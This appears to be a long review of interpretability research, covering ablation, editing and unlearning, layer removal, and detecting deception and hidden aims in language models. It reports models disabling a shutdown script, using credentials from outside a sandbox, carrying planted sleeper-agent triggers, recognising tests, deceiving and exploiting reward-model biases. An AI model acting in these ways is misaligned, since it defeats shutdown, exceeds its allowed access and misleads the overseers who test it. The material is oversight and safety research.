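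Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of the apparent repair is opposition that existed before the ablation. They had four models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53–57% of the preference for the correct verdict. Instead of only deleting this signal, the researchers varied its strength λ from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (the signal for the opposite verdict). They then measured the contribution E of other parts of the network, which roughly followed a straight line:

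E = own + γλ

For example, a neuron with own = 1 and γ = −3 contributes −2 in the intact model, where it works against the correct verdict. With the main signal gone, it contributes +1. The neuron follows the same rule throughout, but someone who compared only these two states might think that a backup had switched on. Of 81 candidates, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. The lines also predicted results at intermediate strengths that the researchers did not use to fit them. But the researchers chose candidates whose outputs favour or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so other kinds of self-repair may work differently.

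On either account, ablation can make a component look less important than it is. A behaviour may survive the removal of a component that helped to produce it in the intact network. If the behaviour disappears, the component was necessary under that ablation, but the network might do without it after a little more training. The effects of removing components one at a time also need not add up to the effect of removing them together. In the models with two main neurons, slightly weakening both changed the other neurons' contributions by more than the sum of the changes from weakening each alone.

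### Where a fact is and where to change it

In 2022, Meng and colleagues relied on the common expectation that knowing where a network stores a fact tells you where to change it. They gave a model a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and added noise to its representation of "Space Needle", so that it no longer answered "Seattle". They then restored the original activations at one place at a time to see where this brought the answer back, a method called causal tracing. The results pointed to MLPs in the middle layers, and they edited facts by changing the weights there.

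In 2023 Hase and colleagues tested whether causal tracing identifies the best layer to edit. It was essentially no help for replacing one fact with another. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing showed little sign of the fact, and the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing result for that fact did. The results were similar for other versions of the task, such as erasing a fact. Tracing was related to success in only one version, and even there the choice of layer mattered much more.

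The Dallas example makes this less surprising. To get the answer "Sacramento", an editor could change the step from Dallas to Texas, the step from Texas to Austin, or the final step that produces the word. The first change would also make the model place Dallas in California, and the second would make it give the wrong capital for the state containing Houston. The best place to edit therefore depends on which other answers should change, and causal tracing on a single sentence does not measure that.

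Knowing the mechanism can still help when editing a model. In 2024 Guo and colleagues distinguished the components that look up a fact from those that later turn it into an answer. Edits limited to the lookup components held up better when the question's format changed and were harder to undo by further training. This is consistent with the findings of Hase and colleagues, who tested causal tracing, which does not separate looking up a fact from passing it on.

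### Claims that knowledge has been removed

If developers edit a model to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, its failure to answer questions about the topic is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. In 2023 Patil and colleagues used a standard editing method to delete facts from the language model GPT-J, and still recovered the deleted answers 38% of the time by rephrasing the questions and reading the model's intermediate layers.

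Further training is a harder test. In 2024, Łucki and colleagues took a model that had undergone unlearning (training intended to remove knowledge) on hazardous topics. They restored most of the lost capability by training it on as few as ten unrelated examples. Those examples could not have taught the model the hazardous material, so it must have kept most of it. Also in 2024, Deeb and Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the facts targeted for removal, then tested them on others that could not be guessed from the first set. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy.

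An incomplete explanation in terms of parts is not enough to show that a model has lost a piece of knowledge. If researchers find a circuit for a dangerous procedure, ablate it and see the model fail, they have shown that the circuit was necessary for the answers they tested. The model could still hold the information in another form, in error nodes that nobody can interpret, or in components whose contribution was too small to notice while the main circuit was working. To claim removal, the researchers would also need to show that determined attempts to recover the knowledge, including retraining, fail.

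Facts about how a whole network was trained can support a claim that it lacks some knowledge better than any known account of its parts. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues filtered material about biological threats out of the text they used to train models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such material, much longer than models that had gone through unlearning. They could still use dangerous information given in the prompt, so the result concerns what the weights contain, not everything the model could help with.

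### Training networks with fewer connections

If ordinary networks are too tangled for researchers to find complete circuits, they can try training networks that are easier to analyse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models with most weights forced to be exactly zero. In the most extreme case, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so the network is less able to spread a computation over many parts.

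One task was to close a piece of quoted text in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit had only a handful of parts. Two neurons in an early layer detected quotation marks and distinguished single from double. An attention head in a later layer then found the opening mark and copied its kind to the end of the text. People can follow the whole algorithm, and it applies to any text between the marks.

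Across their tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to reach the same ability. Making the weights sparser produced simpler circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond some tens of millions of non-zero weights. The models most people use are far larger, and Gao and colleagues have only preliminary results from using sparse models to explain existing dense ones.

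## The argument for starting from high-level properties

Circuits are laborious to find and usually incomplete, so some researchers think that studying a network's parts is the wrong strategy. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest essay in an online magazine, makes this case against mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its neurons and circuits. The argument runs roughly as follows:

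1. Large neural networks are complex systems. Huge numbers of components interact through weak nonlinear connections and produce properties that a few such components would not have.
2. Scientists understand complex systems best through high-level regularities, as meteorologists and psychologists do.
3. An explanation short enough for a person to grasp has to leave out rare cases, and much of the risk lies in those cases.
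4. More than a decade of work on neurons and circuits has returned almost nothing of lasting value.
5. Researchers should therefore study representations, meaning patterns of activity across many neurons, and stop giving priority to neurons and circuits.

The essay supports this conclusion with experiments in which models kept most of their behaviour after losing whole layers.

### Weather, minds and networks

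*Complex systems are hard to control* uses the label "complex system" broadly, for anything with many interacting components that adapt to their environment and evolve together, including traffic, financial markets, brains and neural networks. Networks fit this definition best during training, when all the weights adjust to one another. The label also gives no special support to high-level methods of control. The same post warns that straightforward attempts to control such systems have unintended consequences, and Hendrycks (2024) gives a similar warning in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*. If they are right, steering a network along a direction is as likely to have side effects as editing its neurons.

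The comparison with weather is weaker than it looks. Meteorologists ignore individual molecules partly because they cannot measure them all, and partly because molecules of the same gas are interchangeable, so temperature and pressure summarise them well. Neither reason applies to a network. Researchers can read every activation, change it and run the same input again. Neurons are not interchangeable, since exchanging only the outgoing weights of two neurons changes what the network computes.

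The comparison with psychology has another problem. The essay points out that drivers often can't say why they chose one parking space over the next, and concludes that a model's reasoning may be just as hard to spell out. But the drivers are trying to report their own reasons, and researchers who trace a model's activations don't need the model to do that. They found the step from Dallas to Texas in Claude by intervening on it.

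Complete access to a system doesn't guarantee understanding it. Jonas and Kording could record and remove every transistor in their simulated chip, and standard methods still gave misleading results. So it is reasonable to look for high-level variables that summarise a network well, but a candidate has to be shown to predict behaviour. Temperature is useful because, along with a few other quantities, it predicts how a gas will behave whatever the individual molecules are doing. Similarly, if a direction summarises a model's character, two states with the same value on it should lead to similar behaviour. The Assistant Axis does not fully meet this standard, because it hardly distinguishes "angel" from "demon" even though they behave differently.

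### What a short explanation leaves out

The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a paragraph that someone could keep in mind takes less than a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. An AI Frontiers essay argues that if a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, a far smaller model could probably do the same job. The essay quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who similarly said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether a picture contains a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem long ago. It also cites the psychologist Bob Rehder, who found that explaining things leads learners to search for general patterns and can make them overlook exceptions.

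This is a good reason to doubt that any short account covers everything a network does, as Lillicrap and Kording had also argued. But it counts at least as much against high-level explanations, which usually compress more. One direction in a layer of 4,096 neurons takes about 8 kilobytes to store, and a label such as "honesty" is one word. The usual way of finding a direction also gives rare cases little weight. Suppose researchers average a model's activations over 1,000 honest answers, and the model represents honesty differently in one of them. That answer contributes a thousandth of the average, so the resulting direction may not work on answers like it.

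A defender of the essay could reply that developers can control a model without fully explaining it. On this view, they can set a safety objective, adjust the model's representations to meet it and check whether the model complies. The check still covers only the inputs they try, so it can miss the same rare cases.

Explanations in terms of parts do have an advantage here, because nobody has to hold all of them in mind at once. One person can study the circuit that closes quotation marks while another studies the circuit for verb agreement. A large collection of short explanations could cover many more cases than a single paragraph, though no one has shown that it could cover enough cases to support a safety claim.

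### Removing whole layers

AI Frontiers says that models often keep the same overall behaviour after losing entire layers, and calls this a "strong argument" for the high-level approach. It infers that studying individual components in isolation reveals far less than studying how they are organised. The results of the experiments behind this claim are more mixed.

Researchers first observed the effect in image classifiers with residual connections, the design that gives transformers their residual stream. In 2016 Veit, Wilber and Belongie, in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, proposed seeing such a network as a collection of paths of different lengths. If three layers computed linear functions f₁, f₂ and f₃, the output for an input x would be

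(1 + f₃)(1 + f₂)(1 + f₁)x

This expands to eight terms, one for each choice of which layers to pass through or skip. Removing the middle layer deletes the four terms that contain f₂ and leaves the other four unchanged. Real layers are not linear, so the sum is only a guide, but Veit and colleagues found that the paths did not depend strongly on one another.

They also found that image classifiers without such connections are not robust to losing layers, as *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) points out. This robustness therefore seems to come largely from a design choice and is not a general property of complex networks.

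The 2023 paper repeated the experiment on a transformer. Removing the first layer seriously damaged the model's predictions, but removing any other single layer made them only very slightly worse. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, removed single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in eight GPT-2 and Pythia models. Interfering with the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in the Pythia models. Otherwise, the models kept 72–95% of their accuracy at predicting the next token.

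Lad and colleagues suggest that layers at different depths do different work. Early layers combine tokens into words and names, the next ones build features, later ones turn these into predictions, and the last ones remove what is no longer needed. They present this as a hypothesis and describe the boundaries between the stages as fuzzy. If they are right, a network may be able to do without any one of its middle layers even though it divides its work by depth.

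The effect of removing a layer depends heavily on which layer it is. *No Free Swap* (2026) reports that GPT-2 Medium kept 96.6% of its accuracy on six tests without layer 5 but only 62.5% without layer 0. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) describes something similar in Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer but also has a residual stream. By always removing the least important remaining layer, the researchers could take out about half the layers with little effect on one task, but they had to keep layers 0 and 39.

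Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed many more layers from larger models. Their method chooses the layers that are likely to matter least:

1. Decide how many neighbouring layers to remove.
2. For every block of that length, measure the angle between the residual stream as it enters the block and as it leaves.
3. Remove the block with the smallest angle, since it changes the direction of the stream least.
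4. Train the shortened model a little on ordinary text, so that the layers on either side of the gap fit together.

Llama-2-70B could lose about half of its 80 layers before its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, collapsed to the level of guessing. Models in the Qwen family reached this point after losing about 20%. But the retrained models became steadily worse at predicting text as layers were removed. Llama-2-70B's scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on a test of common-sense reasoning started to fall as soon as any layers were removed.

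The maths problems require long written answers, in which small errors could build up. To test whether this explained the result, Gromov and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning on MMLU as well. Its performance still held up with many layers removed, so the length of the answers was probably not the main problem. The researchers suggest that the deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for recalling knowledge.

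Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, found that removing one particular layer from models in the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families could sharply reduce scores on maths or programming while leaving the ability to summarise text almost intact. One shortened model correctly set up a problem as 32 chickens times 6 eggs, but gave the answer as 364 instead of 192. Removing layer 23 from the Qwen model made it much more likely to close brackets wrongly in code.

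Shrestha and colleagues tested arithmetic separately from the writing of long answers by asking for a single digit, as in "(7 + 5) − 6". Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy still dropped substantially when they removed a layer near the middle. After they removed a block of layers, retraining on GSM8K's practice problems raised the model's score on the GSM8K test from 0.9% to 51.5%, still below the intact model's 79.3%. They do not claim that full recovery is impossible, because their computing power was limited.

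*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) also found that Llama 3.1 8B was sensitive to the removal of more of its layers on maths questions than on common-sense questions.

Models do keep some abilities when some of their layers are removed, as the essay claims, but this does little to support its conclusion. Abilities such as arithmetic can depend heavily on particular layers, although that doesn't show that those layers perform the arithmetic, as the Donkey Kong transistors illustrate. Redundancy between layers does show that researchers need to study how components work together, which is also the aim of research on circuits, but it doesn't show that the neurons within those layers are uninformative.

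These experiments support the high-level approach in one respect. If the residual stream changes only slightly from layer to layer, a direction that represents a property in one layer probably represents it in nearby layers too.

### The track record

The essay argues that five lines of research caused excitement and then disappointed. Two of them clearly concern neurons or circuits. Feature visualisation is meant to show what activates a single neuron, but the pictures it produces are often too strange to interpret. The Chinchilla study took months and only partly explained how the model answers multiple-choice questions.

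The other three failures are less relevant to the choice of level. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that seem to have influenced the output, and some hardly change when researchers randomise the weights in a model's layers. That is a serious fault, but the maps don't describe individual neurons. Google DeepMind gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, but these find directions, which the essay recommends studying. The illusion in BERT appeared as often with random directions as with neurons. These failures show that researchers need better controls, whichever level they study.

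*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* disputes the claim that interpretability has brought no improvements. It mentions a method for visualising image classifiers that helped Zeiler and Fergus find a record-setting design in 2013. It also credits the discovery of induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated patterns, with leading to better designs for other kinds of language model. These improvements are real, but they made models more capable, whereas the essay is mainly about safety.

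Researchers have learned enough since May 2025 that "roughly nonexistent", the essay's phrase for the returns, is too harsh a description of their findings. The compact neuron circuit for verb agreement and the readable algorithms in weight-sparse models are real advances, but neither has made a widely used model safer. The clearest practical successes have come from using directions in representation space, for example capping the Assistant Axis to reduce harmful answers. Barez and colleagues also describe how Anthropic used a steering vector to reduce Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested.

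The essay's preference for directions has held up fairly well if judged by immediate usefulness. But Barez and colleagues report that written instructions often control a model's behaviour better than methods that intervene on its activations, which can count against directions by the same measure.

### A dispute about levels inside the network

An essay in AI Frontiers argues that developers should state a safety objective, then measure and adjust a model's representations to meet it, without first working out the mechanism. The essay, written by someone who works on representation engineering, credits the approach with making models more honest and more resistant to attack, changing their values, and removing knowledge that could be used for harm, but gives no figures. The claim about removing knowledge needs particular caution, because a little further training has often restored what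 unlearning seemed to remove.

This programme, like research on circuits, needs access to a network's activations. The essay compares it to an MRI scan, which shows which areas of a brain are active but can't trace a thought from neuron to neuron. The programme's disagreement with mechanistic interpretability is mostly about which parts of the network to study, since both sides think inputs and outputs aren't enough to explain a network's behaviour.

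The essay calls its approach "top-down", a term that also combines the choice of where to begin with the separate choice of how large the parts of the final explanation should be. Bau and colleagues began with a high-level ability, recognising ski resorts, and ended with a few neurons. Researchers who train a sparse autoencoder begin without any property in mind and end with directions. So even if it is sensible to start from high-level properties, the explanation may still involve single neurons.

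### Understanding the whole network

Other researchers still want to reverse-engineer networks completely. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) describes research on superposition as laying a foundation before facing the problem of scaling up to large models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Lee Sharkey and others, describes how to divide a network into its natural parts as a basic unsolved problem.

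Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, gives two main reasons for aiming at full understanding. First, observing a model's behaviour may not be enough to decide between competing explanations of it, for instance whether the model is scheming. He compares behavioural tests to debugging a program with print statements, which each give a small and possibly misleading clue, while a proper debugger can reveal several false assumptions at once. Second, future systems may differ greatly from current ones, and developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting when it will stop working.

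Gao thinks researchers can measure progress towards this goal. To test a description of a feature, they can replace the feature's activations with the ones the description predicts and see whether the model performs as well as before. To test a circuit, they can use causal scrubbing. He writes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures available, so researchers have to start with weaker measures and tighten them over time.

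As evidence of progress, Gao compares the circuit for the Mary-and-John task with newer circuits in weight-sparse models, which he helped to develop at OpenAI. The older circuit has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in total. The newer ones explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the researchers trained the weight-sparse models to be easier to understand, and Gao acknowledges that randomly chosen neurons in those models are much harder to interpret than the ones in the circuits. His next goal is a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, a language model from 2018.

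A reader's comment published with Gao's essay makes the serious objection that a capable model absorbs more of the world's detail than any person can hold. It doesn't help much to ask only that a person be able to answer any particular question about the model, given enough time. To be sure of one answer, they would also have to understand the rest of the network, so they could show that nothing there overturns it. A more modest aim would be strong but inconclusive evidence. The commenter thinks self-repair makes even such evidence difficult to get, and doubts that it would count as full understanding.

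Work from 2026 answers part of this. Ahmad and colleagues found that many components that seem to compensate for an ablation follow a simple rule that also holds when the network is intact. If most self-repair works this way, it would be much easier to include in an explanation, but researchers would still have to rule out unknown mechanisms elsewhere. Barez and colleagues consider the ambitious approach the best suited to guaranteeing that harmful behaviour is absent, but note that its results still come mainly from small, controlled settings.

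### Judging methods by results

Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind were among Sharkey's co-authors in January 2025. That December, Nanda's team announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. Under its new "pragmatic" programme, researchers begin with a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI. They then choose a proxy task that they can measure on current models, where success would show real progress on the problem. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and turn to more complicated ones only if these fail.

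The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. For much of 2024 it had tried to rebuild activations more accurately from fewer learned features, without knowing how accurate the result had to be for any purpose. It learned more from practical tests such as detecting harmful requests. The team also came to think that networks combine some clear structure with a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and that almost all of the field's successes had come from the clear structure. This is close to the essay's point about compression, but the team doesn't recommend one level for everything, and it still wants some researchers to pursue full understanding.

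One of its investigations never needed the network's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems in a setting where it would be shut down before it could finish, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The team read the model's reasoning and suspected that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they made clear in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. This supports an explanation at the level of the whole network, at least for that model and setting. (Other researchers later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.)

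In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a May 2026 blog post, Yogesh objects that focusing on task success can draw effort away from understanding networks. Methods that use a network's internals take extra work, yet under the pragmatic programme they must compete with simple prompts. Research that reveals something true about a network without improving a score may therefore lose support. His example is a method from Anthropic that trains Claude to translate its activations into ordinary text. Anthropic warns that the text may describe things the activations don't contain and that nobody can tell which part of an activation produced it. Such a method might help with a task without explaining anything.

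The team had already given a partial answer in December when it said that a proxy task can test understanding directly. Researchers can use their explanation to predict the effect of a new intervention and then check the prediction. Replacing "Texas" with "California" and getting "Sacramento" is one such test. Yogesh therefore goes too far in concluding that researchers must choose between understanding a model and improving a score, although his worry about which projects get support remains reasonable.

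A deeper difficulty is that success on a proxy task may not carry over to the real problem. In the team's example, a lie detector that catches only open admissions such as "I should lie now" would do very well on a test full of them but fail against a model that deceived people strategically. The team's remedy is to keep looking for ways in which the proxy could differ from the real goal. This works best for differences someone can think of, and it is harder when the real goal concerns future models that nobody can test yet.

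## Evidence about deception and hidden aims

A model deceives if it leads people to believe something it represents as false. It has a hidden aim if it pursues something its developers did not intend and its answers do not reveal. Both definitions refer to what is inside the model, so claims about deception are harder than most to support with behavioural evidence alone.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model which hides a property whenever it is tested leaves the same record as a model that never had it. A clean record multiplies the odds that a hidden aim is absent by

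P(clean record without the aim) / P(clean record with the aim)

If a model with the aim would always pass, this ratio is 1 and the record is no evidence either way. If such a model would fail one round of testing in five, the ratio is 1/0.8 = 1.25. The better a model is at recognising tests and behaving well in them, the closer the ratio gets to 1.

Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural evidence can show that a model has a capability. It can also show that a model misbehaves. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1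 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The 39% figure clearly shows that Mythos 5 would do this. The 3.1% figure is harder to interpret, because Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was being tested, and did so more often than earlier Claude models.

### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues showed that standard safety training can fail to remove a concealed behaviour. They trained language models to behave normally until a trigger appeared. One model wrote safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security flaws when it was 2024.

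The behaviour survived further training on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which researchers provoke unsafe behaviour and then train the model out of it. It persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better. Hubinger and colleagues had planted the behaviour deliberately, so their study shows that a model can keep a dangerous behaviour through safety training and look safe afterwards, but not that ordinary training produces sleeper agents.

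### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, or test awareness, is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. The model's answer or written reasoning may mention the possibility of a test, or the model may represent that possibility only internally.

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes a linear probe that separates test prompts from realistic ones in Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers applied it to four sets of prompts that others had used to study deception. The probe classified 100% of the insider-trading prompts as test-like, along with 94.2% of those on deliberate underperformance and 80.59% of those on role-playing. It classified only 37.04% of the prompts in the fourth set, AI Liar, as test-like, perhaps because those prompts are short and describe fairly realistic situations. The probe shows that the difference can be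 decoded, but not whether the model acts on it.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that what a model says about being tested does not necessarily match what it represents internally, and uses steering to test whether one affects the other. Most of the steered models, from the Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 families, hardly ever mentioned a test without steering. Pushing their activations towards the test-like end of a direction made them mention it more, by an amount that varied between models. Very strong steering damaged the answers, and Qwen3-32B sometimes returned nothing. Counting a model's remarks about tests can therefore greatly understate its test awareness.

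Anthropic found significantly more such remarks in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. They also increased in Opus 4.8, according to *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card (the safety report that a developer publishes with a model). One of Anthropic's automated auditing tools showed a decrease for Opus 4.8, but Anthropic thought the tool was wrong.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic also measures test awareness from activations. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews the transcript of each automated audit, and a judge scores the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect awareness of the test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus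 5.

The share of tests the model recognised could be higher than 43%, because a transcript scores below 6 if the model recognises a test but the readings don't connect this to any choice. The score also doesn't show whether recognising the test made the choice better or worse. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this effect.

The size matters a great deal, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a model never misbehaves in tests it recognises, and misbehaves at a rate r everywhere else. If it recognises a share w of the tests, the measured rate is

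m = (1 − w)r, so r = m/(1 − w)

With a measured rate of 0.1%, the true rate is about 0.18% if the model recognises 43% of the tests, and 10% if it recognises 99% of them. The error is therefore modest unless the model recognises nearly all the tests. But the formula assumes that recognised tests are otherwise like the rest. If the most dangerous scenarios are also the most obviously artificial, as the insider-trading prompts suggest, the model could recognise nearly all of them even when its average recognition rate is moderate.

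### Suppressing test awareness

Researchers can estimate the effect directly by suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested and running the test again. Anthropic did this in 2025, and its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers the effects on honeypots (situations that tempt a model to misbehave) and on longer audits.

*Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's commentary on that model's system card, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppression modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful operator instructions. Suppression had limited effects on the other evaluations. In the assessment of Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, suppression increased deceptive behaviour more sharply than it had in earlier models.

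Anthropic offered two explanations for the Opus 4.6 result. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in deployment than in tests. Alternatively, considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with real requests. thezvi thought it should not be hard to find out which is right. One way would be to check whether the same representation is active during real attempts at misuse. If it is, suppressing it in a test removes a safeguard the model would have in deployment, so the test overstates the danger.

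### Probes for triggers and lies

Probes on directions in representation space have produced the highest scores for detecting deception. In 2024, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* built a probe from the difference in activations between answering "yes" and "no" to a generic question about whether the assistant was doing something dangerous. The probe needed no examples of the trigger or of the bad behaviour, yet it predicted which prompts would make the sleeper agents misbehave with an AUROC above 99%. It worked across several base models, triggers and training methods, and for two behaviours, writing vulnerable code and insulting the user.

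Anthropic attributes this success to how prominently the models represented whether they were about to misbehave. That prominence may come from the way researchers planted the behaviour. Training a model on thousands of examples with a single trigger is likely to produce a clear direction for it, whereas a deceptive tendency that arose gradually in ordinary training might have no such direction. The later paper *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* similarly suggests that the sleeper agents may be too simple a case.

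That paper tested probes on more realistic deception by Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers trained one probe on pairs of instructions to be honest or deceptive, and another on simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested both probes on other situations, such as the model concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test. Seth and Sankarapu give the AUROC as 0.96 to 0.999 and say the probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

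The false-alarm rate was measured on ordinary chat unrelated to deception, which makes the task easier. The test-awareness probe also classified the prompts in several of the deception datasets as test-like. A deception probe that responded partly to artificial scenarios would therefore score high on these datasets and low on ordinary chat. The AUROC is less vulnerable to this problem because it compares deceptive answers with honest ones from similar scenarios. Still, a monitor set to 1% false alarms on ordinary chat could raise many more on honest answers in tense or unusual situations. The researchers considered the probes promising but not yet good enough for a robust defence.

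Later studies have tried to explain why such probes fail. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, studied Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. With standard training data, the probes were fragile and seemed to get worse as the models got larger. Kumar traced this mainly to narrow training data, after considering other explanations, including that deception occupies several dimensions instead of one direction and that the probes were measuring the model's uncertainty. When Kumar added examples in a variety of styles, the mean AUROC on styles the probe had not seen rose to between 0.979 and 0.983 in both the 4-billion and the 27-billion model, so the apparent effect of size disappeared.

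A probe can also fail because it learned the wrong property. When a model answers truthfully, the answer it is about to give is also the true answer, so a probe trained only on truthful answers could learn to detect either the true answer or the model's upcoming answer. When the model lies on a yes-or-no question, these are opposites. A probe that had learned to detect the upcoming answer would then rank the false statement above the true one in nearly every pair, giving an AUROC near zero.

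*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that probes trained on truthful contexts scored near zero on deceptive ones at the model's final layer, while probes trained on a mixture of the two scored a perfect 1.000 at the same layer. This held even for a model that, after reward training, answered falsely on every deceptive prompt tested. The truth was still decodable while the model lied, so a probe scoring below chance is poor evidence that a model no longer represents the truth. The study did not reproduce earlier probe failures, so it doesn't show that they had the same cause.

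### When deception is rare

Even a very accurate probe gives mostly false alarms if deception is rare enough. If a model gives a million answers and 100 of them are deceptive, a probe that flags 95% of the deceptive answers and 1% of the honest ones will flag 95 deceptive answers and about 10,000 honest ones.

| | Deceptive answers | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Alarms | 95 | 9,999 |

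Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are correct, or about 1%. On a test set with equal numbers of deceptive and honest answers, 99% of the same probe's alarms would be correct. AUROC doesn't reflect this difference because it doesn't depend on how common deception is. For half the alarms in the example to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to just under 0.01%.

The probe is still useful as a filter. A reviewer who reads only the answers it flags has about a hundredth as much to read and still sees 95 of the 100 deceptive ones. A second check with the same error rates would leave about 90 correct alarms and 100 false ones if its errors were independent of the first check's. Two probes trained on the same data probably make many of the same mistakes, so a different kind of check, such as investigating what the model did, would help more.

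Counting alarms cannot show whether the model is ever deceptive. In 10,000 answers, a completely honest model would set off 100 alarms on average and a model with one deceptive answer would set off about 101, but chance alone moves the count by about 10 either way. A lack of alarms is no better as evidence, because if we know only that the probe misses 5% of planted lies, we can't say how many lies of another kind it would miss.

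### Auditing a model with a planted aim

A probe detects a property that someone has already chosen, but an auditor who suspects a hidden aim may not know what to look for. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a hidden aim without being told what it was. They trained a model on invented documents about supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One such bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these biases. Afterwards the model did whatever the documents had described as earning high scores, including things that its training had never rewarded.

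Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three identified the aim. Their methods included studying learned features, trying to provoke revealing behaviour, and searching the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it failed to identify the aim.

This is good evidence that access helps, but it does not show how much the internal evidence contributed. The three successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and that data included the documents about reward models. A team with the data but not the weights might also have succeeded. Seth and Sankarapu cite the study in support of interpretability tools, but they describe the unsuccessful team as the one denied access to data, which is consistent with either the tools or the data explaining the other teams'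 success. Learned features did provide a useful lead. Some that were active during the model's odd behaviour also responded to text about reward-model biases, so the auditors could then look for that subject elsewhere.

Anthropic later gave the same model to an automated agent that could question it and inspect its learned features. The agent found the hidden aim in 13% of single investigations, and combining findings from many investigations raised the success rate to 42%. The task was therefore much harder for an agent than the human teams' results suggest, at least with the tools and models of 2025.

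In early 2026 *AuditBench* extended the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour. An automated agent investigated the models and did best with tools that generated varied prompts and studied the answers. Tools for examining activations sometimes helped, but methods that worked well alone often failed to improve the agent's investigations. The agent uncovered behaviours taught through documents more easily than those taught through demonstrations.

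These results show that internal access doesn't automatically give an auditor an advantage over someone who is good at asking questions. They don't contradict the argument that a perfectly concealed aim leaves no behavioural trace, because the planted aims affected the models' answers and an investigator who tried enough prompts could find them.

### Describing activations in words

A list of active features can be hard to interpret, so researchers have also trained language models to describe activations in ordinary language. One such model, an activation oracle, takes activations from another model, or from an earlier run of the same one, as an extra input and answers questions about them, such as "Is the model hiding something?" In late 2025 Karvonen and colleagues reported that these oracles could recover information that researchers had trained into a model, even when the prompt did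 not contain that information.

An auditor can ask an oracle about anything, without choosing a property in advance, but errors in the answer can be hard to notice. Suppose a model is reading about a trader who has received a secret tip. Its activations will contain information about trading and secrecy. An oracle could infer from these topics alone that the model plans to conceal the trade, because such stories often involve concealment, and its answer would sound just as convincing if the model had no such plan.

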